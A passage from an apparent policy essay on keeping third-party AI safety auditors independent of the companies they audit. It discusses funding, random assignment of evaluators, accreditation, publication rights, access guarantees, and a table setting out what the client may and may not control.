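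The published timetable does not cover who will check the auditors, who qualifies as one, how a company chooses one, what an auditor may publish, or what happens if a company dismisses one. The board committee that will review the company's compliance is part of the company. A task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is coordinating the government's side, but by early December it did not appear to have been given any power to inspect or reject an auditor.

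Still, the accord should bring outsiders into companies that have rarely admitted them, and they may find faults that staff have missed, as METR did in Anthropic's arguments. But the auditors will start under much the same arrangement as in Gujarat, where the company chose and paid the auditor, although the factories there at least faced a regulator that could shut them down.

### Who should pay and who should choose

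It helps to separate the question of who pays the evaluator from the question of who chooses it. Suppose an evaluation is worth £500,000, and an evaluator has a 90% chance of getting the next contract if its report is gentle and a 50% chance if it is harsh. A harsh report then costs it £200,000 in expected income. If a pooled fund pays but the company still chooses the evaluator, a harsh report costs the same amount. If an outsider instead draws one of three qualified evaluators by lot each time, each has a one-in-three chance whatever its last report said, so a harsh report does not reduce its expected income.

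Pooled funding is still worth having because it stops a company from delaying payment or haggling over the fee. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that developers would pay into, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum through its founding members. The sums are modest, since one AAL-2 audit for each of the six companies would cost about $6 million or somewhat more, compared with the $10 million that started the AI Safety Fund. However, the Forum's members are the companies under audit, and they could shrink the fund after a bad year or appoint managers who prefer agreeable evaluators. Fixing contributions several years ahead and choosing managers from outside the industry would reduce that danger.

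Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer has a better incentive than a developer because it loses money if an audit is too lenient. But it only cares about losses it would have to cover, and losses from the worst AI accidents could far exceed any policy's limit. Government funding avoids both problems but introduces political pressure. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on any of these alternatives and don't recommend any of them.

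Having a third party assign evaluators at random deals with the conflict more directly. In AI, though, the draw may pick a team that doesn't know the subject or that the company can't trust with its secrets. The third party can limit the draw to evaluators with the right skills and security, and let the company object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor. Even if only two evaluators qualify, neither can improve its chances of being picked by being lenient. Each assignment could last two years, since evaluators need time to learn a company's systems.

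A government client or a foundation can do this for any test it pays for, if the developer agrees to admit whichever evaluator is drawn. An AI company that wants people to believe its results could also ask an outside body to choose its next evaluator, and publish the fact that it did so.

Accreditation is probably the remedy most familiar to governments. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which could set standards, inspect audits, and withdraw an auditor's credentials. Critics could reasonably argue that its rules would soon be out of date and would turn audits into form-filling, and that expensive credentials would keep new evaluators out of a field that needs more of them. The industry might also capture the body, which is why Brundage and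 colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside AI and auditing.

Gujarat suggests a more basic problem, which is that a credential shows only that somebody can do an honest audit. All of the auditors there had certificates that the regulator could revoke, yet they falsely reported nearly a third of their readings as within the limit. The accrediting body has to repeat some of an auditor's work to find out whether it was honest.

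### Publishing bad news and keeping access

A contract can give the evaluator a right to publish and set a date by which its conclusions become public, whatever they are, so the evaluator knows that a critical report will appear. Companies can fairly object that a full report may contain attack methods or trade secrets, and that a company expecting embarrassment may show its evaluator less. Review before publication, which suits a grantee's paper, also works here if the client can remove dangerous or secret details but not findings.

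A reader then has to trust that the missing passages were dangerous to publish. METR has helped by reading the full version of a company's safety report and stating publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, so that managers can't hide a bad result.

Losing access is harder to guard against, because the company can simply not invite the evaluator next time, without announcing it. It would help if the company promised access to a fixed number of future models, such as the next three major releases, and had to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company withholds something from an auditor without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and report accordingly, as is established practice in financial auditing.

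They also propose safe harbours, which are legal or contractual promises that a company won't sue researchers or close their accounts for testing in good faith. The evaluator would have to follow agreed security practices, and victims should still be able to hold someone responsible. Companies can make these promises without waiting for a law.

The serious objection to guaranteed access is that some evaluators should lose it. After 2026, no developer could responsibly promise to keep supplying a model to a firm whose test machines might be connected to the internet. The promise therefore needs a security exception, which a developer could abuse. One solution is to let the developer cut off access immediately for a stated security reason and have an outside expert review that reason within a week. If the expert finds a real fault, the evaluator regains access after fixing it, or another evaluator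 finishes the test if the fix takes too long. The test goes ahead in either case, so the developer would gain little by inventing a fault.

### What the client should control

The client needs authority over how safely an evaluator works, and should have none over what it concludes. In a contract, the line could look like this:

| | The client may | The client may not |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines | Check their isolation and stop a run that leaves its scope | Use the inspection to learn the test questions |
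| Staff | Reject someone who fails a security check | Reject someone who has criticised the company |
| Method | Forbid a procedure that could hurt outsiders | Choose the tests or the pass mark |
| Draft report | Correct facts and remove dangerous or secret details | Rewrite or delay the conclusions |
| Payment | Withhold it for missing work or a skipped safety check | Link it to the result |
| Access | Suspend it after a security failure | End it because of a finding |

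Different people at the company should handle the security checks and the model's launch. The security team can inspect the machines without reading the draft report, and the staff responsible for the launch should have no say over the evaluator's access or pay. In a small company where the same person does both jobs, an outside inspector can take over the security checks.

Some of the client's decisions will be justified and still distort the results. For example, a client that rightly stops hacking runs for safety may also make its model look less capable than it is. The evaluator should be free to publish how many runs the client stopped, which tests it forbade and what reasons it gave. If the client corrected the draft, the evaluator can print the correction next to the original finding.
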